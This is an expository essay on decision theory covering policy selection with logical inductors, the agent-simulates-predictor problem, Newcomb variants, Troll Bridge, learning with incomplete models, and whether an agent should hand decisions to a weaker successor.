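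With policy selection, the agent chooses on day *m*, when its market still gives the digit a 50% chance of being even. At those odds, a policy of paying has an expected value of $45, so the agent adopts it. By day *n* it knows that the digit is even and that it will get nothing in return, but it follows the policy and pays anyway. This works even if the early stage has some evidence that the digit is even. If it assigns "even" a probability *p*, paying is worth $100 × (1 − p) − $10 × p, which is positive as long as *p* is below 10/11, or about 91%.

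But if the market can already calculate the digit on day *m*, the agent refuses to pay. *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* asks whether an agent must keep paying even when the logical coin looks as obvious to it as 2 + 2 = 4. Under policy selection, the agent pays only for facts that were too hard for it on day *m*. A slower *f* would make it pay for easier facts too, but would lower the quality of the early choice.

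A commenter on the same post objected that counterfactual mugging with a logical coin isn't well defined. If the digit is odd, there may be no single answer to what the agent would have done had it been even. The predictor needs some procedure for answering this, and the procedure can affect which agent does best.

*Doubts about Updatelessness* describes an agent whose idealised beliefs already give the true digit a high probability. When the digit is odd, the agent expects that being willing to pay will earn it $100, so it would pay if asked. When the digit is even, it expects only a loss and refuses. If the predictor just checks whether the agent would pay if asked, this agent collects $100 for odd digits and never pays for even ones. Over many digits, it averages $50 per digit, compared with $45 for an agent that is always willing to pay.

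A predictor could instead falsely tell a simulated copy of the agent that the digit is even, and see whether the copy pays. If the copy believes this, it refuses to pay, and the agent gets nothing even when the digit is odd. An agent with a fixed policy of paying averages $45 in both versions. The case for paying is therefore strongest against a predictor that deceives the copy in this way, or for an agent that can't yet calculate the digit when it has to choose.

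### What the later stage can still use

Stuart Armstrong asked Demski whether an agent could look for these problems at the start and decide then what to do about them. Demski replied that the inductor's first beliefs wouldn't be good enough to recognise them. Armstrong also suggested a commitment to ignore the result of the logical coin. Demski accepted this for that case but doubted that information in general divides neatly into what an agent should ignore and what it should use. A policy can instead specify how the action should depend on each piece of information.

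The second problem in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* shows why this matters. The agent again takes 5 or 10, and it learns a bit that a much stronger predictor doesn't know. When the bit is 1, the agent gets a large reward if the predictor expects that the agent would have taken the 5 had the bit been 0.

An agent that acts on its latest beliefs takes the 10 in both cases, because when the bit is 0 no large reward is at stake, and when the bit is 1 the agent can no longer affect what it would have done with a 0. The best policy is to take the 5 on a 0 and the 10 on a 1. An early stage that doesn't yet know the bit can choose this policy, and the later stage can carry it out. A successor too weak to learn the bit could win the large reward by always taking the 5, but it would get 5 less than the best policy every time the bit was 1.

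The difference is greater in Dai's problem with a million boxes, where the predictor can easily simulate a successor weaker than itself, and that successor will probably pick the empty box. With policy selection, the early stage could choose the long calculation described earlier as its policy, and the later stage would have time to run it. A commenter on *Predictable Exploration* pointed out more generally that an agent can predictably choose a policy whose results are hard to predict.

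Later knowledge can also help in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Demski suggests a policy called NicerBot, which uses the prices on day *n* to estimate how likely the other player is to cooperate, then cooperates with a slightly higher probability. Unlike Dai's program K, it doesn't require the other player to run identical code. But it isn't a stable solution, because a player facing NicerBot gains by cooperating slightly less often than NicerBot does. *Predictable Exploration* adds that a sophisticated opponent might defect to teach the agent a more generous policy.

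These examples show the appeal of choosing a policy early and acting on it later. The early stage has to prevent only the uses of later knowledge that would cost the agent money, and can leave everything else to the later stage. But it has to identify those uses in advance, and the later stage can't correct a bad policy unless the policy allows it.

### A "dirty trick"

Demski was pleased with how many problems policy selection solved, but called it "just a dirty trick" that gave no insight. The agent has to choose after its beliefs have become sensible but before it learns the facts it should not act on, and Demski had no principled way of finding an *f* that gets this timing right. The results also covered only the agent's eventual behavior, which a slow-growing *f* delays further. Policy selection also handles a puzzle in which a creator builds an agent only if it will plant flowers, provided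 the agent chooses before it knows that it exists.

Demski also did not think that policy selection could solve Troll Bridge. In this problem, an agent gets 10 for crossing a bridge and 5 for staying put, but if it crosses only because it is exploring, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets 0. If the agent could prove that crossing leads to 0, it would cross only when exploring, so crossing would lead to 0. The agent can prove this conditional. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" can prove the statement itself, so the agent concludes that crossing leads to 0 and stays put. A slower *f* only delays this conclusion. According to *Troll Bridge*, a fuller account of the problem, an agent using a logical inductor might cross safely many times before it finds the proof and stops.

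Paul Christiano, who helped develop the cooperating programs in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, doubted the Troll Bridge argument and asked what would happen if the market included a trader with 90% of the initial wealth whose trades favored crossing. Demski expected that trader to lose its money as soon as the theorem prover proved that crossing was bad, but agreed that the argument should be checked more thoroughly.

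Christiano also asked whether policy selection got any problem right that UDT2 got wrong. Demski didn't expect so, but named two differences. Policy selection has a precise definition, which UDT2 lacks, and it is only mostly updateless, to a degree that *f* sets. *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* points out that one of the candidate policies can be to think for longer before settling on a strategy, so the two are closer than the fixed day *m* suggests. Policy selection therefore improves on UDT2 mainly by being precisely defined.

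The main weakness is still the quality of the early beliefs. In 2025, Demski and colleagues wrote that a logical inductor's early beliefs "can be almost anything". They also pointed out that if a policy may depend on all of an agent's later beliefs, the agent has to consider statements that list every one of those beliefs, which are far longer than any its inductor has priced so far. Policies like NicerBot avoid this by consulting only a few prices, but the agent then has to know at the early stage which prices will matter. Demski and colleagues proposed extra conditions on an agent's beliefs that might solve both problems, and conjectured that some version of them would be enough for a workable updateless theory.

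## The case for staying capable but easy to predict

Policy selection lets a weaker, earlier stage of an agent decide how the stronger, later stage may act. But perhaps a capable agent can keep the decision and just not work out the forecast. A commenter called ata suggested this under *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010), which Slepnev posted as cousin_it. If the agent knows that simulating the predictor will lead it to two-box and lose, ata asked, can't it choose not to simulate, and count on the predictor to foresee that?

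Slepnev replied that the challenge was to find a general theory that gives this answer automatically. The formal versions of updateless decision theory at the time had no concept of "stop thinking".

### Knowing the forecast and not using it

An agent might prove that relying on a very long proof leaves it with only $1,000, and still go on to find one. In a 2011 discussion of Slepnev's post on agent simulates predictor, one reader pointed out that the agent loses money only by using the long proof. It could find the proof, ignore it and still get the million, but the theory had no rules about which results to use.

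One suggestion was to let each proof use its own length as a premise. The agent and the predictor can both prove that a decision based on a proof that is too long brings $1,000 or nothing, so the agent would prefer a short proof that brings $1,000,000. Slepnev wanted a theory that did this automatically when needed, but said that the post's formalization did not.

Ignoring a known result in this way resembles resolute choice, which means carrying out a plan because you adopted it earlier, even if you would choose differently starting afresh. The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this idea, which comes from dynamic decision theory. Wolfgang Schwarz explains that this field studies problems like escaping from a maze, where an agent's successive choices depend on one another. Here the plan is to take one box, and a finished calculation gives the agent a reason to abandon it. A resolute agent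 can compute the forecast, see that the opaque box is full, and still leave the $1,000 in the other box.

*Reframing LessWrong style decision theory as commitment* similarly attributes the strange recommendations of updateless theory and its relatives to a consideration outside decision theory, something like "cooperating with your past self". Someone who accepts this could agree that two-boxing is the better act once the forecast is known and still think the agent has another reason to one-box.

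Resolve helps an agent only if the predictor can recognise it in time. Drescher's predictor could, but Dai's rewards only an early answer. An agent that computes what Dai's predictor forecast and then resolutely takes one box gets nothing, while an agent without resolve would at least get $1,000.

ata also asked whether an updateless agent would one-box anyway, for the same reason that it pays in counterfactual mugging. Slepnev answered that the agent would find no proof that one-boxing leads the predictor to forecast one-boxing, because it doesn't know that it will use only a small part of its computing power while looking for that proof. An agent that could reason about its own running time might not have this problem.

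### Choosing how long to run

Slepnev explored this idea in the limited predictor problem and gave Dai much of the credit. The predictor simulates the agent for N steps and assumes the agent will two-box if it hasn't finished by then. Dai's two-box variant is essentially the case where N is 10^100.

Slepnev's solutions use agents that search for proofs. In *A model of UDT without proof limits*, the world is a program U that returns a payoff, and the agent is a program A inside it that knows the code of both. The agent works as follows:

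1. It searches for proofs of statements like "if A returns *a*, then U returns *u*" until it has at least one for every possible action.
2. It takes the length L of the longest of these proofs and searches all proofs shorter than f(L), where *f* grows quickly (10^L, for example), for a proof that A will not return some action. If it finds one, it returns that action.
3. Otherwise, it returns the action with the highest payoff it has found.

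The second step protects the agent from a trap, though it looks perverse. In logic, a false statement implies anything. If an agent could prove that it won't one-box, it could also prove "if I one-box, I get $0", and might two-box as a result. An agent that does whatever it has proved it won't do cannot fall into this trap unless its axioms are unsound.

*A model of UDT with a halting oracle* gives the agent an imaginary device that instantly answers questions about provability. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, the agent's axioms prove from the code of U alone that one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000. They can't also prove that one-boxing pays $42, because the two payoffs for one-boxing would together prove that the agent doesn't one-box. The agent would respond to that proof by one-boxing, which would show that its axioms are unsound.

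This agent also solves the limited predictor problem if N is large enough and the predictor can consult the oracle too. Because the oracle does the long computations instantly, the agent's running time has a provable bound. If that bound is below N, the oracle can prove that the simulation will finish and give the right forecast, so the agent one-boxes. No real computer can do what the oracle does, because no program can determine for every program whether it will halt.

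For ordinary computers, Slepnev included the running time in the statements that the agent tries to prove, such as "if A returns *a* and takes fewer than g(L) steps, then U returns *u*". Here g(L) bounds how long the agent runs when it relies on proofs of length L. When the agent acts on such a proof, it returns *a* and stops in time, so both conditions hold. It gets the million whenever N is larger than g(L), where L is the length of the proof that the predictor forecasts correctly.

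That condition is hard to meet. If f(L) is 10^L, then g(L) is roughly 10^(10^L). For g(L) to be below 10^100, the proof would have to be shorter than two symbols, so this agent would miss the deadline in Dai's variant. It would have plenty of time if N were 3^^^3, the tower of exponents from Dai's Prisoner's Dilemma, which is far larger but has a very short definition.

The length of the definition matters because the agent's proof has to include the world program, which contains N. Suppose N is a random number with 1,000 binary digits, so specifying it more or less requires writing it out. Any proof about the predictor is then more than 1,000 bits long. An exhaustive search must first go through all 2^1000 strings of 1,000 bits, which is more than N, so the predictor stops simulating before the search reaches the proof. The agent fails even though it has unlimited computing power and one-boxing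 is as profitable as ever. A program hard-coded to take one box would get the million, but a parent would have to choose it before the deadline and without this proof to justify the choice.

Slepnev noted that the same idea could let a program control other facts about itself, such as how much memory it uses. (UDT2 also lets an agent choose how long it thinks.) But Slepnev's algorithm is meant for problems in which the payoff depends only on the agent's answer and its running time, and giving the same answer earlier never hurts. The million-box problem is different because an early answer there is easier to forecast.

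### Keeping the forecast out of reach

The predictor in the limited predictor problem only watches the agent run. In *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method*, Vladimir Nesov (2012) considered a weak predictor that instead tries to prove that the agent one-boxes, and forecasts two-boxing if it can't. The agent's rule is to take both boxes if it proves, within its first M steps, that the predictor forecasts one-boxing. These steps are a tiny part of the time the agent has.

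If all goes well, the agent never applies this rule, which seems to guarantee failure. The predictor forecasts one-boxing only after proving that the agent one-boxes, and if the predictor's axioms are sound, the agent will. So the agent can't have proved this forecast within M steps, because it would then have two-boxed. The agent may still be able to prove that if it one-boxes, the predictor will forecast one-boxing. In Nesov's plan, the agent finds this proof early and acts on it, while its reasoning is still short enough for the predictor to follow.

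Slepnev asked whether the predictor wouldn't expect an agent with such a rule to two-box. Dai pointed out that an agent going through all proofs up to a certain length must eventually reach the one that traces the predictor's program step by step. Nesov replied that the agent decides long before it gets that far.

Dai also asked how the agent would know which parts of the world to treat as opponents and keep unpredictable. Nesov suggested that it might treat every fact it could this way, as long as it could still predict what would follow from each of its actions. An agent with this kind of knowledge about an event arguably controls it. But Nesov left open the problem of proving that the agent and the predictor would both settle on one-boxing, so this version is less complete than Slepnev's.

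### Learning that computation has side effects

All these agents start out knowing how the predictor works. Vanessa Kosoy, who studies learning agents, objected to this assumption in the comments on *Formalising decision theory is hard* by Lukas Finnveden (2019). A realistic agent has to learn how predictors behave, which normally takes repeated encounters. Kosoy argued that in a repeated Newcomb's problem, any reinforcement learning algorithm (one that learns from rewards which actions to take) will end up one-boxing "simply because one-boxing gives it the money". The agent comes to believe that taking one box causes the money to appear.

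This seems to conflict with the earlier example in which an agent using a logical inductor learned to take the 10 and missed the large reward. But that predictor couldn't tell when the agent would explore. Kosoy pointed out that a perfect predictor needs either an agent that never acts randomly or access to the agent's random bits.

Demski asked what would happen if the predictor were much slower than the agent, and worried that the agent might never settle on one-boxing or two-boxing. Whichever it was doing, a model in which the other pays more would look attractive.

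Kosoy answered that the agent will learn to one-box if the predictor learns from its past choices. Such a predictor is simple enough for the agent to model completely, so the agent can see that one-boxing for long enough will fill the box. If the predictor analyses only the agent's source code and ignores its choices, the agent will learn to two-box. (Kosoy also doubted that this version of the problem is fair.)

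In the first case, the agent one-boxes for the sake of later rounds. Suppose the predictor always expects the agent to repeat its last choice. Two-boxing gains $1,000 now and loses $1,000,000 in the next round, so it is worthwhile only if the agent values a dollar in the next round at less than a tenth of a cent today. Kosoy accepted that an agent this impatient should two-box. Demski replied that a patient agent would also two-box in what it expected to be its last such problem. If the agent can tell which problem is the last, it also loses its reason to one-box in the one before, and so on back through the series.

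Kosoy then described a set-up in which the agent benefits from its restraint within the same round. It depends on hypotheses that describe only part of the world, which Kosoy calls incomplete models. The agent judges such a hypothesis by the payoff it could guarantee itself if the hypothesis were true, whatever happens in the rest of the world.

Kosoy illustrated this with a blackmail problem. A perfect predictor knows whether a house has termites, and demands money from the owner if either the house has termites or the owner will pay, but not both. Suppose the house has termites in 1% of rounds and they cost $1,000,000. One hypothesis is that the chance is 1% whatever the owner does. Under this hypothesis, an owner who refuses to pay can be sure of losing no more than $10,000 a round on average. Another hypothesis is that the house never has termites when the owner pays. This fits everything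 the owner will observe, but it doesn't rule out termites in rounds when no demand comes, so it guarantees only that the loss won't exceed $1,000,000. The first hypothesis gives the better guarantee, so the owner learns not to pay.

Kosoy modelled the "agent simulates predictor" problem as a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma in which the agent can run programs while it decides. Its opponent is a predictor that plays whatever move it expects from the agent, so the game is essentially Newcomb's problem with cooperation in place of one-boxing. At the start of each round, the predictor tries to simulate the agent's move using the agent's current state, the rest of its source code, and any random bits it will use. The simulation succeeds if the predictor has enough computing power to run every program the agent runs. Otherwise the predictor may get the move wrong, and Kosoy suggests assuming that it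 expects defection in that case.

Over many rounds, the agent can learn that the predictor will cooperate "if I don't run expensive programs and I play C" (cooperate). If it also observes its own state, it can learn the exact rule that determines the predictor's move from that state, which is much more detailed. The table below compares the two hypotheses using the earlier payoffs (5 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and, if only one player defects, 6 for the defector and 0 for the other). The last column gives the equivalent in Newcomb's problem.

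| Hypothesis | What it leaves open | Guaranteed payoff | With two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the agent cooperates and runs nothing expensive, the predictor cooperates | Nothing that affects the payoff | 5 | $1,000,000 |
| The predictor's move follows an exact rule from the agent's state | What state the agent will be in | 1 | $1,000 |

The second hypothesis guarantees so little because the agent might be in a state that makes the predictor defect. Cooperating could then bring 0, so the agent can only be sure of the 1 it gets by defecting. Both hypotheses are true, but the agent acts on the first because it guarantees more. As long as the agent can't exploit the predictor to get 6, any hypothesis that guarantees more than 5 will soon be refuted. If the agent defected because it believed that the predictor always cooperates, the predictor would foresee this and defect too, which would refute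 the belief. This also seems to answer Demski's worry that the agent would never settle.

In this set-up, the agent keeps all its computing power but learns to leave it unused in this game, so it can still run programs that need a lot of computation elsewhere. Because cooperating is rewarded in the same round, an agent that has learned this pattern has a reason to cooperate even in the last round.

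Kosoy's account requires the agent to take seriously from the start that running a program could affect the outside world. Most agents in decision theory treat thinking as private and free of consequences. Kosoy considered this wider range of hypotheses more realistic but also more demanding, and thought the ideal agent might expect few side effects without ruling them out. The agent also needs enough rounds to learn the pattern, and may lose money in many of them.

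Kosoy later helped develop this approach into a theory called infra-Bayesianism, and told the podcast AXRP (2021) that it "basically solves all the paradoxes" of this family, including Newcomb's problem and counterfactual mugging. In 2019 Kosoy had thought that learning with incomplete models would fail in counterfactual mugging unless the agent could precommit, because an agent can't learn from experience how the predictor responds to what the agent would have done in a situation that never arose.

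### Practising before the only round

An agent that meets a slow predictor only once can't learn from earlier rounds. In the same discussion under Finnveden's post, Demski answered that it can practise. Suppose the agent receives the source code of the whole problem, including the predictor and itself. It spends the first part of its thinking time on randomly sampled smaller problems of the same kind. It treats each one as a separate episode and tries only to maximise its score in that episode.

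In some of these problems, the agent does better if it decides while a slow predictor can still follow its reasoning. Demski expects the agent to notice this and apply the lesson to the real problem, in effect committing itself while it continues to refine its probabilities. The agent thus learns from practice when to decide, whereas policy selection sets that time in advance with the function *f*.

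Practice also takes time, so the agent might learn the lesson only after the predictor has stopped following its reasoning. Demski accepted that the agent's best option would then probably be to two-box. The method also can't help if the predictor's forecast is already fixed without taking the agent's early thinking into account. Demski offered the method as a model of how such an agent could reason, but didn't prove that it would learn the lesson in time.

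Kosoy objected to the idea that a much weaker predictor could be right in the first round, because a more powerful agent can work out the forecast and do the opposite. Demski agreed that the agent could do this but saw no motive for it. An agent that wants the million gains nothing from proving the predictor wrong, so the predictor has no reason to expect it to try.

### Where the restraint comes from

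A standard updateless agent has none of these dispositions. In 2023, Dai returned to the comments on cousin_it's post and argued that a predictor should still expect an agent using UDT1.1 to two-box, because the agent will "inevitably" simulate the predictor if it has enough computing power.

In reply, Nesov rejected the word "inevitably" and preferred a version of the problem in which the agent can simulate the predictor but doesn't have to, and can decide how to use the result if it does. More recently, Nesov has said that the stronger party needs to avoid sudden changes in its thinking so that the weaker one can still follow it. On this view, an agent could even learn the forecast safely if it kept that knowledge out of the reasoning that chooses the boxes.

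This answers Dai's predictor only if the agent has such restraint and the predictor can tell. Being free to stop thinking doesn't help an agent if continuing is always the right choice under its theory. A designer could build in a rule to stop early, but an agent that followed it everywhere would lose in the problem with a million boxes. Kosoy's learner and Demski's practising agent come closest to answering the objection, because they can learn for themselves when restraint helps.

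Kosoy wasn't convinced that every sophisticated agent must be able to precommit, but suggested that an agent that couldn't might want to create a descendant that could, if it expected to face problems like counterfactual mugging. The descendant would not have to be less capable than its parent.

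## The case for taking both boxes and not delegating

A causal decision theorist would say that an agent that leaves with $1,000 made no mistake, whereas Dai, Slepnev and Demski all treat it as having gone wrong somewhere. The opaque box was already empty when the agent chose, so taking both boxes got it all the money available, and a weaker successor would have found the same empty box.

On this view, computing power isn't the problem either, since it costs money only to an agent that would take one box without knowing the forecast but both after learning it. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, argues that this combination is a mistake, because an agent that would take both boxes whichever forecast it learned should take both without learning it. Neal quotes a reply from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential theory. Ahmed says these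 are two different problems, because the agent's choice is a sign of what is in the box only until the agent learns the forecast.

### Before and after the boxes are filled

The causal case against a handover depends on its timing. Suppose a predictor that is right 99% of the time examines the agent at noon and fills the boxes immediately. At eleven, a causal agent can expect to two-box and get $11,000 on average (0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000). If it hands the decision to a program that always one-boxes, and the predictor can see this, the average rises to $990,000. The handover would cause the predictor to fill the box, so the agent should be willing to pay up to $979,000 for it. At one, the same handover can't change what is in the box, and the successor will leave $1,000 behind, so the agent should refuse even if someone offers it $999 to go ahead.

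In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) agree that a causal agent would bind itself before the prediction if it could. They defend a theory closely related to updateless theory, in which an agent asks which output of its decision procedure would lead to the best outcome. Such an agent one-boxes without having to bind itself first, which they count in their theory's favour.

A reward for changing oneself doesn't show that the changed self is rational. If a billionaire gave a million dollars to anyone who sincerely believed that 7 was an even number, acquiring the belief would be profitable, but the belief would still be false. Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, similarly distinguishes which decision rule an engineer should build into an agent from which act is rational. The best rule to build in depends on the agent's surroundings. If someone intends to punish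 agents that follow functional decision theory, the engineer should build in a different rule.

For a world like ours, Schwarz would build a causal agent that cares about others. It would cooperate with a twin in the Prisoner's Dilemma because it wants the twin to do well, without any change to its decision theory. It would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, but Schwarz thinks such situations practically never arise. A causal theorist can approve of building a one-boxer before the forecast and still think that one-boxing is the wrong act. Decision theorists call an agent that a causal reasoner would build "Son-of-CDT".

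In the discussion under Finnveden's post, Kosoy took a similar position on repeated problems. Kosoy argued that a very impatient agent should two-box now but, if it can, also visibly commit to one-boxing in the next round. It then gets both boxes today and a full box next time. Demski compared this to hyperbolic discounting, in which people's preferences reverse as a reward gets close. In each round, the agent wants to two-box but wishes it predictably one-boxed. Demski thought this regret was a sign of a fault in the agent's reasoning, whereas Kosoy thought it followed from how little the agent cared about the future.

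The line between before and after is less clear when the predictor works by simulation. Neal argues that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a person would be conscious and would have the same thoughts as the original, so a participant couldn't tell which of the two it was. If it is the real one, one-boxing loses $1,000. If it is the simulated one, its choice causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in the real box. With equal chances of each, one-boxing is better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500, even in causal theory. (This assumes that the simulated participant wants the real one to have the money.)

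Neal writes about humans and leaves open whether artificial agents should decide in the same way. But the argument seems to fit Dai's two-box variant, in which the predictor runs an exact simulation of the agent for 10^100 steps. During those steps, a causal agent can't rule out that it is inside the simulation, so it has a causal reason to announce "one box" early. If it is still thinking after step 10^100, it knows that it is the real agent and the box is empty, so it takes both. A causal agent might therefore win the million in Dai's variant without a successor. Drescher's predictor doesn't simulate the agent in detail, so the agent can't use this reasoning there.

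### Whether the winners chose better

One-boxers ask two-boxers why they aren't rich. Schwarz replies that it depends on what one compares. Two-boxing pays $1,000 more if the contents of the box stay the same, but one-boxers do far better if the contents vary with the kind of agent. Schwarz favours judging a theory by its results across many decision problems, regardless of how the agent came to face them, but admits to having no proof that this is the right test. A commenter objected that a two-boxer can't find a full box if the predictor is perfect. Schwarz answered that the predictors in the examples are fallible. Even so, a predictor that is right 99% of the time leaves a full box for only one two-boxer in a hundred.

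Neal describes a problem in which the one-boxers' wealth really is misleading. An "impersonal" predictor makes the same forecast for everyone, based on what most people in the population choose. Suppose participants know that 80% of the population make the same choice, but not which choice. If 80% are one-boxers, every opaque box is full, and one-boxers get $1,000,000 while two-boxers get $1,001,000. If 80% are two-boxers, every opaque box is empty, and one-boxers get nothing while two-boxers get $1,000. Two-boxers do better in both populations. But if we pool one population of each kind, equal in size, the average one-boxer has $800,000 and the average two-boxer $201,000, because most of the one-boxers come from the population whose boxes were full.

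This doesn't carry over directly to a predictor that studies each agent, because an agent in Neal's problem can't get a full box by being a one-boxer, whereas the agent at eleven o'clock could. Still, it shows that comparing the two groups' average winnings isn't enough, because one also has to know how the money got into the box.

Another of Neal's examples is closer to agent simulates predictor. In a story by Viger and colleagues, an oracle called Cassandra interviews a philosophy student and asks only whether she is one. The student two-boxes, finds the opaque box empty, and is glad to have the $1,000. Viger and colleagues meant to make fun of her, but Neal points out that she could have deduced the forecast. She knows that nearly all philosophy students two-box and that Cassandra had nothing else to go on. She is in effect looking at two transparent boxes, and advocates of both causal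 and evidential theory widely agree that one should take both of those. (Yudkowsky and Soares do not.)

An agent that has simulated its predictor is in the student's position. By Neal's definition it no longer faces a Newcomb problem, because it already knows the forecast and its choice tells it nothing more about what is in the box. This defends its final choice well, but not its earlier decision to run the simulation. Neal notes that thinking done before the prediction may causally influence it. If the predictor was still following the agent's thoughts at that stage, a causal theorist can also say that the agent should have stopped and announced "one box".

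### Is it a fair test?

Some causal theorists say that Newcomb's predictor simply rewards irrationality. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a problem could do this. For example, a predictor might reward only agents whose rule is to pick the alphabetically first option, but that would be no reason to adopt the rule. They argue that Newcomb's predictor is different because it responds only to what an agent will choose, however the agent reaches that choice. They informally call a problem "fair" if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on its behavior in that problem.

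They also admit that this is hard to make precise. Suppose a game punishes anyone who does the same as a copy of a particular agent. The rules mention only actions, yet that agent always loses and others can win. Schwarz's more basic objection is that a causal theorist won't accept even the ordinary Newcomb's problem as fair, because the payoff depends partly on what is in the opaque box, which the agent can't control.

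In *Is Agent Simulates Predictor a "fair" problem?* (2018), Chris Leong asked whether agent simulates predictor is fair even if Newcomb's problem is. Leong pointed out that the predictor can forecast only agents whose algorithms are simple enough for it. Two agents might both take one box and find different amounts in it, because the predictor could predict only one of them. How an agent reaches its decision then matters, much as it does in the alphabet example.

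One commenter agreed that the problem doesn't seem fair in spirit, and had defined three classes of fair problems for updateless theory, none of which included ordinary programs running without an oracle. Another thought the problem looks fair if it is one of a long series in which the predictor is a logical inductor. If the agent keeps following the same policy, the inductor eventually learns this whatever the agent's source code is, so only the policy matters. This answers Leong for predictors with enough examples to learn from, but it doesn't help an agent whose only predictor has no similar examples.

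Dai questioned the point of defining a fair class, and suggested looking for the theory that makes the best trade-offs among the problems an agent will actually face. Leong suspected that a theory that did well on this problem would do badly on others. Dai replied that an agent could first work out what kind of problem it faced and then choose a suitable theory, though in agent simulates predictor it would have to do this before it learned the forecast. Leong accepted that agents have to cope with unfair problems as best they can. So even if the problem is unfair, an agent that can get the million by deciding early still has a reason to do so. The unfairness only makes failure on this problem weaker evidence that a theory is defective.

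### Telling a predictor from a fixed response

Kosoy's doubts about fairness went further. In the discussion under Finnveden's post, Kosoy recalled a half-serious joke about a "predictor" for the Prisoner's Dilemma that consists of one line of code:

```
return DEFECT   # I am defecting only because I know you will defect
```

The comment has no effect when the program runs. An agent facing this program should defect, and it would gain nothing by handing the decision to a weaker successor that cooperates. Kosoy worried that a predictor much weaker than the agent may be similar to this program. If so, losing to it does not indicate a flaw.

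Demski conceded that some predictors must be so weak that the agent shouldn't care about them. But a slow predictor may still "see" some of what the agent does early in its deliberation. Demski accepted that deciding early is pointless if the predictor is "absolutely immovable", meaning that nothing the agent does in this round can affect the round's forecast.

This suggests testing whether the forecast would have been different if the agent's early steps had been different. We can give the predictor the code of a slightly altered agent, which announces "one box" at step 1,000, and compare the forecast with the one for the original agent. Both programs are possible, so the test avoids a difficulty that Schwarz finds in functional decision theory, which requires agents to consider what would be true if a mathematical function had an output that it doesn't have.

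The test has to cover the whole process that produced the forecast, because the same line of code is a forecast only if someone wrote it after studying the agent, and is otherwise a fixed response. Suppose a programmer spends a month studying the agent, concludes that it will defect, and leaves behind Kosoy's one line of code. The comment is then true, and if the agent had shown early on that it would cooperate, the programmer might have left a program that returned "cooperate".

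| How the forecast comes about | Would different early steps have changed it? |
|---|---|
| Someone writes "return DEFECT" without looking at the agent | No |
| Someone studies the agent and then writes "return DEFECT" | Yes, if the study covers those steps |
| Neal's impersonal predictor goes by what the majority chooses | No |
| A predictor expects the agent to repeat its last choice | Not in this round |
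| Dai's predictor simulates the agent for 10^100 steps | Yes |
| Drescher's predictor reasons from the agent's theory and computing power | Only if it works out what an agent of that kind does early on |

Only the last row is uncertain. If Drescher's predictor leaves the box empty for every fast updateless agent, without considering whether this one will stop early, it is like Cassandra with her single question, and stopping early would gain the agent nothing.

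A single program can also belong to both categories. The predictor in Kosoy's own learning model simulates the agent when it has enough compute to do so, and may otherwise expect defection. Once the agent has run something that takes too much compute to simulate, it might as well be facing the one-line program. In the same discussion, Nesov suggested that the predictor can then perhaps only give up, and that giving up works as a commitment. If it schemed to get a better result, it would be another player and no longer a predictor.

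Passing the test makes one-boxing worthwhile only if the forecast also changes in the right direction and by enough. Suppose a predictor has a 1% chance of reading the agent's first 1,000 steps, fills the box if it finds a decision to one-box there, and otherwise leaves it empty. Then one-boxing raises the probability of a full box by *d* = 0.01, ten times the threshold of 0.001, so the agent should decide early to one-box. If the chance of reading those steps is below 1 in 1,000, the predictor is too weak to matter and the agent should take both boxes.

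The agent also needs some reason to think the predictor passes. In LaVictoire's case where the predictor has the stronger axioms, the agent can't prove that those axioms are consistent. If they were inconsistent, a long enough search could find a proof of either forecast, whatever the agent was going to do. An agent that acts only on what it can prove therefore has a respectable argument for two-boxing. The argument is much weaker for an agent that can learn from experience and has watched the predictor forecast correctly a thousand times.

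A causal theorist can accept the test and still two-box if the predictor read the agent's program yesterday. A different program would have led to a different forecast, but nothing the agent does today can change the program the predictor read. On this view, handing the decision to a successor today comes too late to help. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor's model of it to two calculators working on the same sum. They think the agent is mistaken to imagine its own answer changing while the model's stays the same. On their view, an agent that can predictably one-box by itself doesn't need to hand over the decision.

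## Whether the parent's knowledge reaches the successor

A weak successor is attractive to a parent because the successor can't compute the predictor's forecast. But the parent may already know the forecast when it chooses the successor, and it may keep running afterwards.

### A model of the handover

Let S be the successor, and let K be everything the parent knows when it picks S, including the results of any calculations it has finished. (This K is unrelated to Dai's program of the same name.) Let M be the number of steps of the parent's reasoning that the predictor can follow. In Dai's two-box variant, M is 10^100.

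The table shows the outcomes for a parent that is updateless in the original form, so once it works out the forecast, it treats the forecast as fixed. The predictor fills the box only if it can tell within M steps that the parent has handed the choice to a program that will take one box.

| When the parent picks S | Is the forecast in K? | What it picks | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within M steps | No | A one-boxer | $1,000,000 |
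| Within M steps | Yes | A two-boxer | $1,000 |
| After M steps | No | A one-boxer | $0 |
| After M steps | Yes | A two-boxer | $1,000 |

The parent can sometimes learn the forecast within M steps, even though repeating an M-step simulation of itself would take longer than that. For example, a parent facing Drescher's predictor could reason in a few lines that such a predictor expects fast updateless agents to two-box. It would conclude that the box is empty and pick a successor that two-boxes. The predictor can follow the same few lines, so it does leave the box empty.

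The payoff is $0 only if the parent has lost count of its own steps. A parent that knows it has passed step M also knows that the predictor stopped without seeing a handover, so it can infer that the box is empty.

The table leaves out S's knowledge of the forecast because it affects the payoff only through what S does. A parent that wants a two-boxer could pick the weak causal reasoner described earlier, which doesn't know the forecast and takes both boxes anyway.

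### Choosing a program as a way of choosing boxes

If the parent can simulate every candidate for S, it knows which take one box and which take both. Even with a thousand candidates, it is then choosing between two actions, which is Newcomb's problem one step earlier. Picking a one-boxer is better exactly when it raises the probability of a full box by more than 0.001 compared with picking a two-boxer. If the parent already knows the forecast and treats it as fixed, the difference in probability is zero. Adding another program between the parent and S only moves the problem back another step.

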